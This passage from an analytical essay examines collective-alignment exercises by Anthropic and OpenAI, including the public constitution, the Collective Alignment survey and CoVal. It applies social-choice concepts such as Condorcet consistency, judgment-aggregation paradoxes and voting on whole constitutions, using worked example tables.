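Anthropic called the work "very preliminary", and it seems to have had little effect on deployed models. According to the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle because of the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

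### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

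An average of 80 per cent could hide a dissatisfied minority. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

A researcher and a language model separately looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to participants' views, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidelines on political content for a broad audience, but declined or deferred changes participants had supported on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had reasons that a survey about single responses would not reveal, such as the risk of mass political manipulation. But the exercise was a consultation rather than a vote, because the company could reject any result.

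The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so the adopted changes may well have reached users, but there seems to be no published comparison of the models before and after. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company is still investing in exercises of this kind.

Later work has mostly collected preferences instead of putting rules to a vote. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, for example, presents a dataset, released under Facebook's name, in which annotators in five countries made 233,319 comparisons of responses. No government appears to have published an exercise that determined the principles of a deployed model.

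### What Condorcet consistency would have required

Condorcet consistency is about choosing one option, but a constitution contains many principles. One way to apply it is to treat the statements as candidates for a single place in the constitution. If people care only about whether they agree with a statement, the statement that the most people agree with wins every pairwise contest, because those who agree with both or neither have no preference. In the table of 100 people, "take a position when asked" then beats "set out both sides" by five votes. Condorcet consistency would therefore give the place to the first statement, while group-aware consensus gives it to the second.

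People who agree with two statements may still prefer one of them. If 100 people all agreed with both, their votes would look the same whether 90 preferred the first or 90 preferred the second. Approval votes on separate statements therefore don't contain enough information to identify a Condorcet winner. The Polis data are also sparse. Each participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, so if the platform had shown statements at random, only about 19 people would have voted on both statements in a typical pair.

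OpenAI's rankings contain the necessary information, though about responses rather than principles. Anyone can count how many participants ranked one response above another and check whether a response beats each of the other three. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the survey, reports an average of about 17 participants per prompt, which is enough to detect a large majority but not a narrow one.

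### Majorities that contradict each other

Another difficulty arises when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Conitzer and colleagues suppose that three evaluators judge one output, and that everyone thinks a model should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it helpful? | Should the model give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
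| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule that every evaluator accepts. As in a preference cycle, the inconsistency comes from combining the votes.

The model therefore gives the output if the developer asks the evaluators about safety and helpfulness and then applies the rule, but withholds it if the developer asks only for their final verdict. Withholding seems better if an unsafe output could seriously hurt someone, since two of the three evaluators see a reason to withhold it, even if their reasons differ. But a verdict on one output doesn't give the model a principle it can apply to others.

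Conitzer and colleagues mention a common remedy, allowing only consistent sets of answers and choosing the one closest to what the evaluators said. In this example, it produces a three-way tie. Each evaluator's set of answers differs from each of the other two on two questions, for a total of four differences. The only other consistent set, no to all three questions, has a total of five.

With more evaluators, the remedy picks whichever of the three views is most common. If 33 evaluators answer like the first, 33 like the second and 34 like the third, the model gives the output, even though 66 of the 100 say it should not. A developer could avoid this by giving the final verdict more weight than the other answers, but would then need to justify the weights.

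Principles can also conflict without being logically inconsistent. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that is "least scary", but also the one that is most creative and as helpful as possible. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary probably weren't thinking of someone who wants a horror story. On assisted dying, the principle of presenting all sides favours the balanced answer (B), respect for human autonomy might favour the direct one (A), and discouraging self-harm might favour a refusal (C). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

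### Voting on whole constitutions

People could avoid some of these conflicts by voting on complete sets of principles. The result can differ from that of voting on each principle separately, even if no principle affects the meaning of another. Suppose five people vote on three proposed principles, and each wants a constitution that matches as many of her votes as possible.

| Person | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
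|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 2 | disagree | agree | disagree |
| 3 | disagree | disagree | agree |
| 4 | agree | agree | agree |
| 5 | agree | agree | agree |

Each statement passes by three votes to two. But the first three people each lost two of the three votes, so they would prefer a constitution with none of the statements. If the group started with no statements, it would add them one at a time, each by three votes to two, and then delete them all by the same margin, so no set of statements is a Condorcet winner.

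If large enough majorities support each adopted principle, more than half of the voters cannot reject more than half of the principles. That would require over a quarter of all the votes on those principles to be against them. About 82 per cent or more of participants agreed with each statement in the public constitution, so a majority would probably not have preferred a constitution with no principles.

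The drawback of requiring so much agreement is that the constitution leaves out what people disagree about. Participants voted on one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the clusters to be included. When these values conflict, the model's response depends on the rest of its training, which the participants did not choose.

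People cannot vote on every possible constitution, because 275 statements can form about 6 × 10⁸² different sets. They could compare a few complete drafts, but this would give the drafters a great deal of power. A sensible compromise would be to use votes on individual statements to find popular principles, write several coherent drafts from them, and ask people to rank the drafts. The Condorcet criterion would then apply directly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked people to rank drafts. Huang and colleagues did not put the finished constitution to a vote against Anthropic's, and OpenAI says it did not check its final proposals with participants.

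Hitzig and colleagues come closer to choosing a whole set, but do so separately for each prompt. OpenAI's participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers kept the full list for each prompt and also made a core list of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, avoiding religious commentary and including relevant Islamic context both have positive ratings on the full list, but neither is on the core list.

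A positive rating on the full list may be only one person's opinion, because participants did not see the criteria that others had written. When Hitzig and colleagues score responses with this list, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If the averages are equal, a criterion that sixteen people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single person rated. The core list has the opposite bias, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

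In a test with 982 people, the higher-scoring response won a little over 60 per cent of comparisons, whichever list the researchers used. The two lists agreed on which response was better about 90 per cent of the time, so leaving out the conflicting criteria rarely changed the result. But the test compared the most popular original response with two rewritten versions of it, and these responses may have differed little on the points that divided people.
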